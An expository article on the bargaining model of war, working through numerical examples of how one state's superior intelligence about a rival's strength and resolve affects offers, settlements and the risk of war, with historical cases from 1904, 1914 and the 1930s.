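# The bargaining model of war when one side has superior intelligence and forecasting

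## How the bargaining model of war works

The bargaining model of war is a theory in political science in which war is a failed negotiation. Two states want the same thing, often territory or influence, and they can agree on how to share it or fight over it. Fighting kills people, costs money and often ruins part of what the two sides wanted. Some settlement should therefore leave both better off than a war would, so the theory has to explain why states sometimes fail to reach one.

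An older and more intuitive account is that states go to war because victory is worth more to them than what they lose by fighting. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe how the bargaining view displaced that account, first in journals and then in widely used textbooks. Motives for war are common, but most pairs of states, even those with real conflicts of interest, never fight. The older account does not explain this, or why the loser did not concede at the start and avoid defeat.

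The bargaining model has two well-known precursors. The US Army War College's *How Is Going to War Like Buying a Car?* credits the economist Thomas Schelling with originating the model in the 1960s. He described conflict as bargaining in which both sides want to avoid a breakdown and each wants the larger share. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, quoted at length in *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), compared diplomats to merchants who have a buying price and a selling price for every concession. The version political scientists now use comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995).

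### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B dispute a stake worth 1. A wins a war with probability p, and the winner takes everything. War reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b, win or lose, in the same units as the stake. A's expected payoff from fighting is therefore p − a, and B's is (1 − p) − b. These sum to 1 − a − b, whereas any peaceful division gives the two states a total of 1, so war leaves them worse off by a + b combined.

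A state's reservation point is the smallest share it will accept rather than fight. For B this is r = (1 − p) − b. A will accept no less than p − a, so it will leave B at most (1 − p) + a. Every division that gives B a share between those two numbers is better for both states than war. These divisions form the bargaining range, and its width is a + b.

With p = 0.7 and a = b = 0.1, A expects 0.6 from a war and B expects 0.2. B will therefore accept any share of at least 0.2, and A will give up at most 0.4. In Fearon's example, two people can agree on how to split $100, or each can pay $20 for an even chance at all of it. The gamble is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

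If p rises to 0.8, the range for B's share runs from 0.1 to 0.3. The range has shifted in A's favour but is as wide as before. Lake and Wan conclude more generally that power affects who gains more from a settlement, not how likely war is. In the model, a weak state gets worse terms but stays at peace if it accepts them. This surprises many people at first, since weakness seems to invite attack.

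Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of the stake, so b is small if B would lose little in a war or if B cares a great deal about what is in dispute. The value of b therefore reflects B's resolve, meaning how much cost and risk B will bear over the stake. With identical armies, a resolute B with b = 0.02 accepts no less than 0.28 of the stake, while a less resolute B with b = 0.25 settles for 0.05.

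If both states know all these numbers and A can make one final offer, A offers B 0.2 and keeps 0.8. B gains nothing by refusing, so it accepts and there is no war.

### What the derivation assumes

The result depends on a divisible stake, on states that act as single decision-makers, and on leaders with no taste for war.

If the stake must go whole to one side, B's share is either 0 or 1. Both values fall outside the range of 0.2 to 0.4, so one of the two states prefers to fight. Fearon doubts that many issues are indivisible by nature. He notes that the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Nobody in 1870 would have proposed that two candidates for the Spanish throne take turns, but he attributes this to domestic politics and convention. Baliga and Sjöström give indivisible stakes more weight, citing work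 on sacred places and on pride and ideology. They also cite the political scientist Robert Powell's objection that a coin toss may not settle such disputes, because the loser may be unable to commit in advance to respecting the result.

A ruler may also benefit from a war while the country bears the losses. Suppose A's ruler stands to gain 0.25 from the fighting itself, perhaps because it silences opponents at home. War is then worth 0.85 to the ruler and still 0.2 to B, which adds up to more than the whole stake. The bargaining range disappears whenever such a private gain exceeds a + b. A commenter on *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, an online essay that applies the model to machine forecasting, gives the example of a dictator who can consolidate power even by losing a war. An accurate forecast of defeat would not deter him. Lake and Wan treat such cases as an extension of the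 model, in which the analyst studies the incentives of leaders and their advisers instead of those of the state.

A taste for war may mean that leaders enjoy fighting, in which case they don't count it as a cost, or that they like to gamble. To model a liking for gambling, suppose both states value a share s at s², so that half the stake is worth only a quarter as much to them as all of it. A now needs about 0.77 of the stake to stay at peace and B about 0.45, so no division satisfies both. If leaders instead dislike gambling and value s at its square root, A needs only 0.36 and B only 0.04, so many divisions satisfy both. Fearon thinks that few leaders have been gamblers in this sense, with Hitler as a possible exception.

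He also assumes that p has one true value, even if the two states estimate it differently. Under these conditions a bargain exists, and some familiar explanations of war are incomplete. For example, the absence of a world government allows states to fight, but it does not explain why they prefer war to a deal that would spare them its losses.

### Private information and the reasons for hiding it

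Fearon's first explanation for war is private information, which means that one side knows something about its own strength, costs or aims that the other does not. If A cannot tell whether B is resolute or half-hearted, it faces a risk-return trade-off between a generous offer that B is sure to accept and a smaller one that may lead to war. Private information about military strength can also produce mutual optimism, in which each side expects to do better in a war than the other thinks it will.

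States can talk, and both would avoid the damage of fighting if they pooled what they knew, so ignorance alone does not explain the war. Fearon adds that states have an incentive to misrepresent what they know. A state that exaggerates its strength or resolve may get better terms. It may also want to understate its strength to protect a surprise attack, or hide its willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor. Lake and Wan give the example of battle plans. Disclosing them might persuade the likely loser to concede, but it would also destroy whatever advantage the plans gave.

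This is why cheap talk, meaning statements that cost nothing to make, does not help. Imagine that A believed what B announced and offered 0.28 to a B that called itself resolute and 0.05 to any other. The half-hearted B would gain 0.23 by making the resolute B's speech. Both versions of B would therefore make it, and A would learn nothing from hearing it. Fearon proves that, so long as A does not choose its demands at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had been silent. (He conjectured that the result also covers random demands, without proving it.)

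July 1914 is an example of the problem. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but three days earlier the German secretary of state had cabled his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". German leaders knew that Russia had reason to issue such warnings whether or not it meant them.

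Costly signals, such as mobilising troops, signing an alliance or staking a leader's reputation at home, are more credible than cheap talk because a bluffer would rather avoid them. But they are informative partly because they carry a real risk of war, so a state may have to raise that risk to show that it would fight. Fearon allows that words can also be credible when states deal with each other often enough to build a reputation. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) models a threatened state that can arm, find new allies or strike first, as well as back down or stand firm. Because a bluffer's threat may provoke these countermeasures, plain diplomatic statements in his model can change what states believe about each other's intentions.

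### Promises that states cannot keep

Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem, which can arise even when neither side has secrets. A deal fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it. He gives the example of two gunslingers, each of whom would rather live in peace than face a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can safely accept one.

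The analogue between states is a large advantage from striking first. Suppose A wins with probability 0.85 if it attacks and 0.6 if it waits for B to attack. With costs of 0.1 each, A will hold back only if it has at least 0.75 of the stake, and B only if A has at most 0.7. Both sides would still prefer some divisions to war, but under any division at least one of them gains by attacking first. Fearon thinks this extreme is rare and that first-strike advantages more often narrow the range of possible bargains, which makes other obstacles worse.

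The thing in dispute may make whoever holds it stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. A declining state may also fight now because its rising rival cannot credibly promise to keep its demands modest once it is stronger. These problems can arise even when each side understands the other perfectly, so better intelligence does not remove them.

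### One state sees and the other does not

In the standard version of the model, A makes the offer and B has private information. When A has superior intelligence, it may instead know B's strength, limits and plans almost completely, while B is unsure of A's forces and costs, how much A knows, and what A will do later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models the last of these uncertainties as a game in which a state is about to gain a decisive advantage through powerful AI. Only that state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. It sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive conflict. The stronger state is trying to prove its restraint, whereas in the usual signalling problem a state tries to prove its resolve.

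A's intelligence advantage is its superior ability to observe B's present condition, to forecast B's choices, and to forecast the course of a war. A state can have one of these three abilities without the others, though people often treat them as the same.

One task is observing B's forces, including how many missiles B has, where they are, and whether the crews are ready. These are physical facts about the present that affect p but do not determine it.

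Another skill is reading B's limits and intentions, which means knowing r, the least B will accept. A state that has read the instructions to B's negotiators may know r exactly and have no idea how a war would go. Knowing p but misjudging r is more dangerous. Suppose A counts every tank and correctly estimates p at 0.7, but puts b at 0.1 when it is really 0.02. A offers 0.2, B wants 0.28, and they fight. B also acts on its own estimate of p, right or wrong, so A has to know B's beliefs as well as its capabilities.

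Each state must also forecast the war itself, which depends on both armies, on allies and on decisions that nobody has made yet. In Fearon's strict theory, two rational states with the same information must reach the same forecast. He accepts that real analysts may differ because some cope better with complexity, but he classes this as bounded rationality and sets it aside. That difference is hard to set aside when A has better forecasting tools, because A might then predict the war better than B from the same facts.

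The difference between strength and resolve also affects whether bargaining can guarantee peace. Baliga and Sjöström report that if only preferences are private, every type of state will accept a division in proportion to military strength (here 0.7 to 0.3), so a mediator could propose it, but no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace if military strength is private.

One expectation is that the advantage moves settlements in A's favour. If A knows r, it offers 0.2 where it might otherwise have offered 0.28 to be safe, and B accepts because it would get no more from war. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lends this some support, saying that restraint becomes harder to encourage the less each side knows about capabilities and resolve. However, that claim is about both sides, and here only one of them learns anything. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* cites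 a finding that states with reconnaissance satellites are less likely to be in high-casualty disputes. It also says better prediction should lower the risk of war between a great power and a small one, at least to the extent that private information is the cause.

The rival expectation is that the advantage makes bargaining more dangerous. The same essay notes that states under observation have a motive to create new uncertainty, and that a great power may find a predictable small one easier to attack. Abbas, in *Artificial Intelligence, Deterrence and the Psychology of War*, worries that leaders who think they can anticipate every response may lose the caution that uncertainty gave them. Lindsey (2016), in a dissertation on intelligence and diplomacy, finds that states will often fail to gather information about their opponents, so the ability to gather it does not break the link between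 uncertainty and war. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War?* puts more weight on commitment problems than on secrets in the approach to superintelligence.

Partial information can make war more likely. In *Learning to Fight*, Fey (2015) models a state that makes an offer without knowing its own chance of victory, but receives one noisy, informative signal about it. If total war costs are 0.2, as in the example above, his formulas give a 0.80 risk of war without the signal. A bad signal leads the state to make a more generous offer, but the risk rises to 0.84 because the opponent is probably strong and the state does not concede enough to make up for this. A good signal lowers the risk to about 0.67. The two signals are equally likely, so the signal reduces the average risk to about 0.76.

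Before Japan went to war with Russia in 1904, according to Fearon, a far superior intelligence service had given its military a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in Northeast Asia. The Japanese chief of staff estimated a 50 percent chance of victory if Japan attacked at once. The Russians thought their own victory almost certain and made no real concessions in the talks of 1903. Japan could not correct them because they had no reason to believe its claims about its army, and explaining how it meant to win would have spoiled the plan.

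## What a state offers when it knows how little the other side will accept

Many settlements fall inside the bargaining range, so the model needs a rule for picking one. The simplest is the take-it-or-leave-it game, in which A makes one final proposal for a division and B either accepts it or goes to war. In Fearon's version, A seizes as much of the disputed territory as it likes without negotiating, and B decides whether to accept the loss or fight to reverse it.

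If A knows r, the least B will accept, it offers B exactly r and keeps everything the two states save by not fighting, a + b. Powell points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a fully informed A would therefore always rather give B r than fight, however high r is.

### Two possible rivals

Suppose both states agree that A's chance of winning a war is p = 0.7, and A's cost of war is a = 0.1, so A expects 0.6 from a war. A knows that B's cost of war is either 0.05 or 0.25, but not which. If it is 0.05, B is resolute and the least it will accept is r = 0.25. If it is 0.25, B is irresolute and the least it will accept is r = 0.05. Blainey thought that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, but Fearon used a model of this kind to show that war can begin without such a disagreement.

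A has two offers worth considering, 0.25 and 0.05, because an offer in between gives an irresolute B more than it needs to accept and still leads a resolute B to fight. If A offers 0.25, B accepts whatever its cost, and A keeps 0.75. If A offers 0.05, an irresolute B accepts and A keeps 0.95, but a resolute B fights and A gets only 0.6. A therefore faces a risk-return trade-off: compared with the larger offer, the smaller one gains it 0.20 if B is irresolute and loses it 0.15 if B is resolute.

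Let q be the chance that B is resolute. The stingy offer is worth 0.95 − 0.35q to A on average, which is more than 0.75 if q is below 0.20/0.35, or about 0.57. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, give the general threshold as the difference between B's two possible costs divided by the sum of B's higher cost and A's own cost. A lower cost of war therefore makes A more inclined to gamble, but a better chance of victory does not, because the threshold does not contain p.

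Now suppose that A's intelligence service finds out which B it faces.

If the probability q that B is resolute is 0.4, an uninformed A makes the stingy offer of 0.05 and runs a 40 percent risk of war. An informed A offers 0.25 to a resolute B and 0.05 to an irresolute one, and there is no war. B is no worse off, because a resolute B gets the 0.25 it expected from fighting and an irresolute B gets 0.05 either way.

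If q is 0.7, an uninformed A makes the generous offer, so there is no war for better intelligence to prevent. An irresolute B receives 0.25 although it would have accepted 0.05. The extra 0.20 is an information rent, which B loses once A can tell that it is irresolute.

| Chance that B is resolute | A's offer without knowledge | Risk of war without knowledge | A's average payoff without knowledge | A's average payoff with knowledge | Source of A's gain |
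|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 40% | 0.81 | 0.87 | The costs of wars that no longer happen |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0% | 0.75 | 0.81 | The irresolute B's information rent |

A gains 0.06 in both cases, so it would pay its intelligence service the same amount. But the advantage can bring either peace or a larger share, depending on what A believed beforehand. At 0.4, B has no reason to mind what A finds out, while at 0.7 an irresolute B has a good reason to hide its type.

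Moderately reliable intelligence can be worse for peace than none. Suppose q is still 0.7 and A has a source that identifies either kind of B correctly 70 percent of the time. A report that B is irresolute lowers the chance that B is resolute to 50 percent, which is below the threshold, so A switches to the stingy offer. Such reports arrive 42 percent of the time and half of them lead to war. The overall risk of war therefore rises from zero to 21 percent, while A's average payoff rises from 0.75 to about 0.76. With a source that is right 90 percent of the time, the risk would be 7 percent, and with a perfect one it would be zero. A noisy signal lowered the average risk of war in Fey's model of a state unsure of its own strength, but it raises the risk here because A, without a source, would make an offer that both kinds of B accept.

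Powell also objects that models of this kind, which assume that a fully informed A always prefers a settlement, give a strange account of the 1930s. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions while they were unsure what Hitler wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became more confident that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy, and war became more likely. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the prime minister that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

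### Estimates with a margin of error

Intelligence services usually have to estimate r within some margin of error, rather than choose between just two possible rivals. Suppose the true value of r is equally likely to lie anywhere within d of A's estimate. Let S be what A gains, compared with fighting, if B accepts an offer equal to the estimate. A can add a safety margin m to its offer in case B is more resolute than it looks.

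B accepts if its true reservation point is no more than m above the estimate, which has a probability of (m + d)/2d. A then gains S − m. Its average gain over fighting is therefore

(S − m)(m + d)/2d.

A larger margin makes acceptance more likely but leaves A with less when B accepts. The expression is greatest when S − d − 2m = 0, so the best margin is

m = (S − d)/2.

A never has to add more than d, because a margin of d satisfies every B that could be out there. The formula reaches this cap when S = 3d. If S is smaller than that, some possible versions of B will refuse, and the risk of war is (d − m)/2d, or

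(3d − S)/4d.

If S is 3d or more, the risk is zero.

If S = 0.2 and the maximum error d is 0.1, A adds 0.05 to its estimate of the least the other side will accept and runs a 25 percent risk of war. If better intelligence halves d to 0.05, A still does best by adding 0.05, but that margin now covers every possible error, so the risk falls to zero.

Only A benefits from that improvement. Its average gain over fighting rises from about 0.11 to 0.15, while B's falls from about 0.06 to 0.05. If A then eliminates its remaining error, it prevents no further wars and takes B's remaining 0.05. Greater accuracy reduces the risk of war until d falls to S/3, or about 0.067 in this example. Below that, it only gives A a larger share.

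The risk of war depends on the ratio of S to d. If a state finds a way to halve the total cost of fighting, it must also halve its error to keep the risk the same.

Nakao (2024), in *Simultaneous Battles and Sequential Battles in Bargaining Models of War*, derives an equivalent result for an attacker that knows only that the defender's cost of war lies between zero and a maximum. If the attacker's cost is 0.1 and the maximum is 0.2, his formula also gives a 25 percent risk of war. The risk rises with the maximum but always stays below 50 percent.

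These formulas apply to uncertainty about B's costs. An error about B's military strength would also change what A could expect from a war, and therefore the best margin. A must also know how far its estimates can err (d), or it may add too much or too little. Even if A has d exactly right and chooses the best margin, it will sometimes end up at war because B lies in the part of the range that A decided not to cover. *War Is in the Error Term* compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads, and the comparison applies almost literally to this model.

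### When B can make a counteroffer

So far B could only accept A's offer or go to war, but real negotiations often last longer. Leventoğlu and Tarar ask why a state would abandon talks for a destructive war when it could make a counteroffer. They give the example of the Agadir crisis of 1911, in which Germany first demanded the whole of the French Congo in return for accepting a French protectorate over Morocco. After several rounds of offers, Germany settled for much less without a war.

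In their model the two states take turns making offers, either can go to war in any round, and each keeps its existing share of the stake until they agree. The outcome depends on B's patience. In the example above, B might start with none of the stake and value next round's benefits at 90 percent of today's. The most that A would ever give up is 0.4. If B were sure of getting 0.4 in the next round, waiting would be worth 0.36 to it, and even a resolute B would prefer that to fighting for 0.25. Their formulas then give an equilibrium in which A, if it is at least as patient as B, offers 0.36 at once and every B accepts, so there is no risk of war whatever A believes about B.

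If B values next round's benefits at less than 62.5 percent of today's, a resolute B fights when it receives a stingy offer, because even 0.4 in the next round is not worth waiting for. Leventoğlu and Tarar suggest that a state may be this impatient because its leader expects to lose office soon, messages travel slowly, or the other side is mobilising during the talks.

A's investment in learning r does not lower its offer in the peaceful equilibrium, because that offer, 0.36, depends on the most that A would concede and not on r. Knowing r tells A the least that B will accept, but B can still hold out for more. Even if A knows that B is irresolute, patient states can settle on any share for B between 0.05 and 0.36.

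However, peace is not guaranteed even when B is patient, because equilibria in which A gambles exist at every level of patience. Leventoğlu and Tarar argue, but do not prove, that patient states are unlikely to play these equilibria, which require a resolute B to expect none of the savings from peace if it waits. Their B also knows A's costs, so it can work out that A will concede at most 0.4. If A knows B's costs but B does not know A's, B cannot work out this limit. If A's cost of war were 0.03, for example, A would concede at most 0.33, and holding out for 0.4 could lead to war. B would then face its own risk-return trade-off. Leventoğlu and Tarar suggest that when both sides are uncertain, they might settle on a division in proportion to their military strength, which here would give B 0.3.

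*Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?* (Fey and Kenkel 2019) defends the simple game. It covers a very broad class of bargaining procedures in which B has private information about what it would get from war. As long as neither side randomises and chance does not intervene in the talks, every equilibrium has the same outcome as some take-it-or-leave-it offer. An irresolute B can copy a resolute one's offers and refusals as easily as its words, so all versions of B that settle must get the same terms. The procedure can therefore change how generous those terms are and which versions of B refuse them, but only A's intelligence can match the terms to B's resolve.

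They extend the result to talks in which delay is costly, and they attribute the difference between their result and Leventoğlu and Tarar's to how time is treated. If states keep their existing shares while they talk, delay wastes nothing overall and some settlements can come late. If delay reduces the value of any agreement, B immediately either settles or fights.

Fey and Kenkel also show that no other bargaining procedure would give A a better result on average than its best ultimatum. In their model, A makes the same first offer whether or not it can bargain again after a refusal. A would be tempted to improve a refused offer to avoid a war, but if B expected this, every version of B would refuse the first offer, and A would learn nothing from the refusal. In Nakao's model, the chance to bargain again can even make the first offer harsher. The attacker has to win at sea before it can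 invade, and it can make a new offer between the two battles. A defender that has turned down a generous first offer is probably very resolute and will be hard to satisfy later, so the attacker gains less by being generous at the start. If the two battles cost about the same, war is more likely than when both take place at once.

Fey and Kenkel examined 406 international crises between 1918 and 2007. They counted a demand as an ultimatum if it was specific, carried a threat of force and set a deadline. The estimated effect of an ultimatum on the chance of war was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They would expect this result if states choose the procedure that suits them best. But it is not strong evidence for the theory, because the same pattern could arise if ultimatums raise the risk of war but states mostly send them to rivals they expect to give in.

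Leventoglu (2011) finds that even when one side has full power to set the rules of the negotiation, the likelihood of war still depends on what information is private and which side has it.

### B's power to refuse

An offer of exactly r leaves B with nothing to lose by refusing. B accepts it in the model, but real people may not. Economists have often run experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Players often turn down offers of less than about a fifth of the total, even though any positive amount is better than nothing. The 0.05 that A offers an irresolute B is well below a fifth.

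Suppose B's government would rather fight than accept a share below 0.15, which it would regard as a humiliation. Its reservation point is then 0.15 by definition, and if A estimated 0.05 from B's likely losses, A has misread it. Satellite photographs and budget figures would not reveal the mistake. A would lose little by avoiding it, since offering B 0.15 would still leave A with 0.85, compared with 0.6 from a war.

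The experiments may exaggerate the danger, because someone who refuses one dollar out of ten loses only a dollar, while a government that refuses terms may start a war. Still, states sometimes refuse. *Ultimatums, bargaining, and the duty to preserve alternatives to war* (Dolan, 2022) lists Austria's ultimatum of July 1914 and NATO's 1999 demand that Serbia accept the Rambouillet Agreement among the ultimatums that led to war. These cases do not show that pride caused the refusals, since a state may also refuse because it expects to do better in a war than the other side thinks it will.

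An offer of exactly r can also prompt B to find out how strong it is. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa 2026) studies a receiver that does not know its own strength at first but can pay to learn it in secret, for example through military exercises or weapons tests. Suppose B expects 0.2 from a war, but the true figure could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3 with equal probability. If A offers 0.2, B is indifferent between accepting and fighting, and a secret test that would tell it which to choose is worth 0.025 to it on average. If A offered 0.25, B would fight only if the test showed a figure above 0.25, so the test would be worth only about 0.006. Offering exactly r therefore gives B the strongest incentive to acquire private information, which A's intelligence service was supposed to have eliminated.

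In their model, the risk of war is highest when learning takes B a moderate amount of effort. If it takes a lot, B does not bother, and the two states settle. If it takes little, A knows that B has learned its own strength and chooses its offer accordingly. At moderate levels of effort, A cannot tell whether B has learned anything. A may then make the low offer it would make to an informed B, which might know it is weak and accept, but an uninformed B will reject that offer. To keep its advantage, A therefore has to watch what B is learning about itself as well as B's present condition.

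### Arms or intelligence

A state that wants a larger share can also buy weapons. In the earlier example, where B's cost of war is either 0.05 or 0.25, suppose A can afford either perfect intelligence or new weapons that raise p from 0.7 to 0.75. The weapons lower B's two possible reservation points to 0.20 and 0, so A gains 0.05 whatever it believes about B. Intelligence is worth more than 0.05 only if q is between one third and three quarters, where A is most unsure which cost B has.

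If q is 0.3, A buys the weapons but still makes the stingy offer and runs the same 30 percent risk of war as it would without them. Intelligence would have removed that risk, but A would have gained only 0.045 from it. A state that is fairly confident its rival is weak may therefore have too little reason to check.

Weapons that reduce A's own losses have a different effect because they make an uninformed A more willing to risk war. Suppose q is 0.6 and p is still 0.7. If war costs A 0.1, an uninformed A makes the generous offer and there is no war. If new weapons cut that cost to 0.05, the threshold rises from 0.57 to 0.67, which is now above q, so A switches to the stingy offer and the risk of war rises from zero to 60 percent. Perfect intelligence would prevent all of those wars, but its value to A has fallen from 0.08 to 0.06 because fighting by mistake now costs A less.

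## Military capabilities and resolve as objects of intelligence

A state that wants to know B's reservation point, r = (1 − p) − b, can study B's military strength or its resolve, which is reflected in b. Economists would call b a private value because it affects only B's payoff from war. B's strength is a common value because it changes p and therefore both states' payoffs.

### Why A needs to know the reason

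Suppose A believes that p is 0.7 and that war would cost each side 0.1. It expects 0.6 from a war and plans to offer B 0.2. Its intelligence service then reports that B will refuse anything below 0.28. B may be more resolute than A thought (b is 0.02) or stronger (p is 0.62). A should offer 0.28 in either case, but if B is stronger, A would also do worse in a war. The table shows both cases, followed by two in which B is easier to satisfy than A thought.

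| What A learns | Least B will accept | A's payoff from war | Most A would concede | Loss to A if it still offers 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is more resolute (b = 0.02) | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| B is stronger (p = 0.62) | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| B is less resolute (b = 0.25) | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| B is weaker (p = 0.85) | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

If A ignores the report and still offers 0.2, B fights. A loses more from that mistake if B is strong than if B is resolute. A strong B can also hold out for more in longer negotiations, since A would now concede up to 0.48. If B is easier to satisfy than A thought, A concedes 0.15 more than it needs to, whatever the reason.

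The reason for B's minimum also matters while A is unsure what that minimum is. Suppose the least B will accept is either 0.1 or 0.3. If the difference comes from resolve (p is 0.7, and war costs B either 0.2 or almost nothing), A would get 0.6 from war in either case. A then does better by offering 0.1 than 0.3 unless the chance that B is resolute exceeds two thirds.

If the difference comes from strength (b is 0.1, and p is either 0.8 or 0.6), only a strong B refuses the stingy offer. A therefore fights only when its chance of victory is lower, and gets 0.5. The stingy offer is now better only if the chance that B is strong is below one half. Suppose that chance is 60 percent. If A judged the war by its average chance of victory, 0.68, it would expect about 0.71 from the stingy offer. It would actually average 0.66, less than the 0.70 it could have had without risking war.

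### Results that hold for any bargaining procedure

In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) look for results that hold however the states negotiate. The states may use ultimatums, counteroffers, mediators or arbitrators, as long as either state can always reject a settlement and fight.

A theorem called the revelation principle makes it possible to study many bargaining procedures at once. In theory, any procedure can be replaced with a neutral party who hears each state's secret privately and then announces the outcome the original talks would have produced. If a weak state could gain by lying to the neutral party, it could also have gained by imitating a strong state in the original talks. The analysis therefore needs to cover only arrangements in which no state gains by lying.

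Both states have secrets in this model. When the secrets concern only costs, an arbitrator can prevent war with the proportional division that Baliga and Sjöström describe. Fey and Ramsay add that almost no other division always avoids war. If costs might be as low as zero, each state's expected share must equal its chance of victory, however resolute it is. If resolute states expected more, irresolute ones would imitate them, so resolute states can do better only if there is some risk of war. If A knows B's costs, A escapes this restriction, because an irresolute B can no longer pass for resolute.

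Secrets about strength are harder to deal with. Suppose states A and B each have an army that is either strong or weak, with equal probability, and each state knows only its own army's strength. A wins a war with probability 0.7 if the armies are both strong or both weak, 0.9 if only A's is strong, and 0.5 if only B's is. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.06.

A strong A does not know which B it faces, so it puts its chance of victory at 0.8 and wants at least 0.74 of the stake. A strong B puts its own chance at 0.4 and wants at least 0.34. These minimum demands add up to 1.08, more than the whole stake. An arbitrator cannot reserve generous terms for strong states, because weak ones would claim to be strong. Every bargaining procedure therefore carries some risk of war. If a strong A and a strong B could see each other's armies, they would settle on 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B.

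The general condition compares the costs of war with the optimism of the strongest states. Here the two strong states' estimates of their own chances add up to 1.2, so a procedure can guarantee peace only if the total cost of war, a + b, is at least 0.2, but it is 0.12. A third party could make up the difference by adding 0.08 to what the two states have to share, for example through aid.

Suppose A finds out how strong B is, and B knows that it has. If B is strong, a strong A puts its chance of victory at 0.7 and will accept no less than 0.64, while B will still accept no less than 0.34. These minimum shares add up to 0.98, which is less than 1, so a procedure that gave B 0.35 regardless of A's strength would avoid war. If B is weak, giving it 0.15 would do the same. One-sided intelligence can therefore make it possible to guarantee peace even though B still does not know how strong A is.

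Even when some bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, states may not use it. Fey and Ramsay discuss a model in which only the receiver of an ultimatum knows p, the probability that a particular state would win a war. If p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8, some procedure can guarantee peace once the combined costs of war reach 0.1, but the ultimatum does so only once they reach 0.2. Their theorems also address only whether the risk of war can be zero, not how large it is when it can't be.

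### Options short of war

A state that dislikes an offer can respond with measures short of war, such as imposing sanctions, arming rebels, launching cyberattacks or bombing a single site. In *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, Kenkel and Schram (2023) add such actions, which they call hassling, to Fey and Ramsay's general approach. A defender in their model has private information about what it would get from a war, and whatever makes it better or worse at war may also affect how well it can hassle.

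If war and peace are the only options, a state with a higher private payoff from war is never worse off and never less likely to fight. If states can also hassle, neither conclusion always holds. In one example, a defender that is weak in war would get 0.2 from fighting and 0.5 from hassling, so it hassles. A defender that is strong in war would get 0.4 from fighting and 0.3 from hassling, so it goes to war and ends up worse off than the weak defender.

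A state that is stronger in war can also get a worse peaceful settlement. Among the types of defender that avoid war, one that hassles more, meaning it takes more limited action, must get a better settlement, or it would have no reason to do the extra hassling. The qualities that help a state in war may make hassling more costly for it. For example, a navy that has spent its budget on warships for major battles may be poorly equipped to deal with low-level harassment at sea. If both the total cost of hassling and the added cost of each further step are higher for such a state, it hassles no more than a state that is weaker in war, and often less, in which case it gets a worse settlement.

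The same hidden strengths can help in both war and limited action. In 2006 Israel discovered that Syria was building a nuclear reactor, which Israeli leaders considered a threat to their country's existence. Israel had a secret electronic weapon that could disable Syrian air defences. The weapon would have been useful in a full war, but Israel used it in 2007 in a limited raid to bomb the reactor. Kenkel and Schram find that if hidden strength helps more with limited action than with war, stronger states are less likely to go to war. They leave it to empirical research to establish which pattern applies to a given weapon or government.

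A needs to know what B would get from harassment as well as from war. If B would get 0.2 from fighting and 0.3 from harassment, an offer of 0.2 may avoid a war but still lead to months of cyberattacks.

### Observing forces, plans and resolve

Tanks, ships and missiles are physical objects that a rival can photograph, track and count, and AI is making this collection more powerful. Resolve is harder to observe because it consists of what leaders would be willing to bear. Fey and Ramsay note that Britain in the 1930s was relatively well informed about German armaments but unsure what Hitler wanted.

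A state can be confident of an opponent's resolve but uncertain about its military capabilities. Before the 1973 war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself resolutely, since it had done so in 1967. They did not know how well its army would respond to a surprise attack on two fronts. They could not have learned this by counting units, because it depended on mobilisation, training and decisions under pressure. A state may not even know this about its own army, a possibility that Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa study.

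Leaders may not decide how many casualties they would accept, or what a disputed province is worth to them, until a crisis forces them to. In that case, A could read every document in B's foreign ministry before the crisis and still not learn B's resolve, because B's leaders would not yet have determined it.

A's offer can change the least B will accept, which is what A is trying to measure. Suppose B would accept 0.2 in a private deal, and A has estimated this correctly. If A issues a public ultimatum instead, B's government may lose support at home by giving in. If it values that support at 0.08, the least it will accept rises to 0.28, and A's estimate is now too low. A demand can also lead B to mobilise troops, but A can observe the mobilisation.

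States can sometimes remove uncertainty about their strength by showing what they have. Lindsey's 2015 article *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* describes a case from the American Civil War. In September 1862, Confederate troops attacked the Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky, and lost. A Confederate army of about 24,000 then arrived and demanded surrender. The Union commander, John Wilder, had already heard claims of such strength and refused to surrender without seeing the evidence. A Confederate general let him ride along the lines and count the guns, and Wilder then surrendered.

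The tour required almost nothing of the Confederates, and it convinced Wilder when their messages had not. Lindsey adds other cases. In 1759 the British besieging Fort Niagara let the French commander meet captured officers from the force that had come to relieve him. In 1887 Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador a secret treaty between Germany and Austria to get better terms from Russia.

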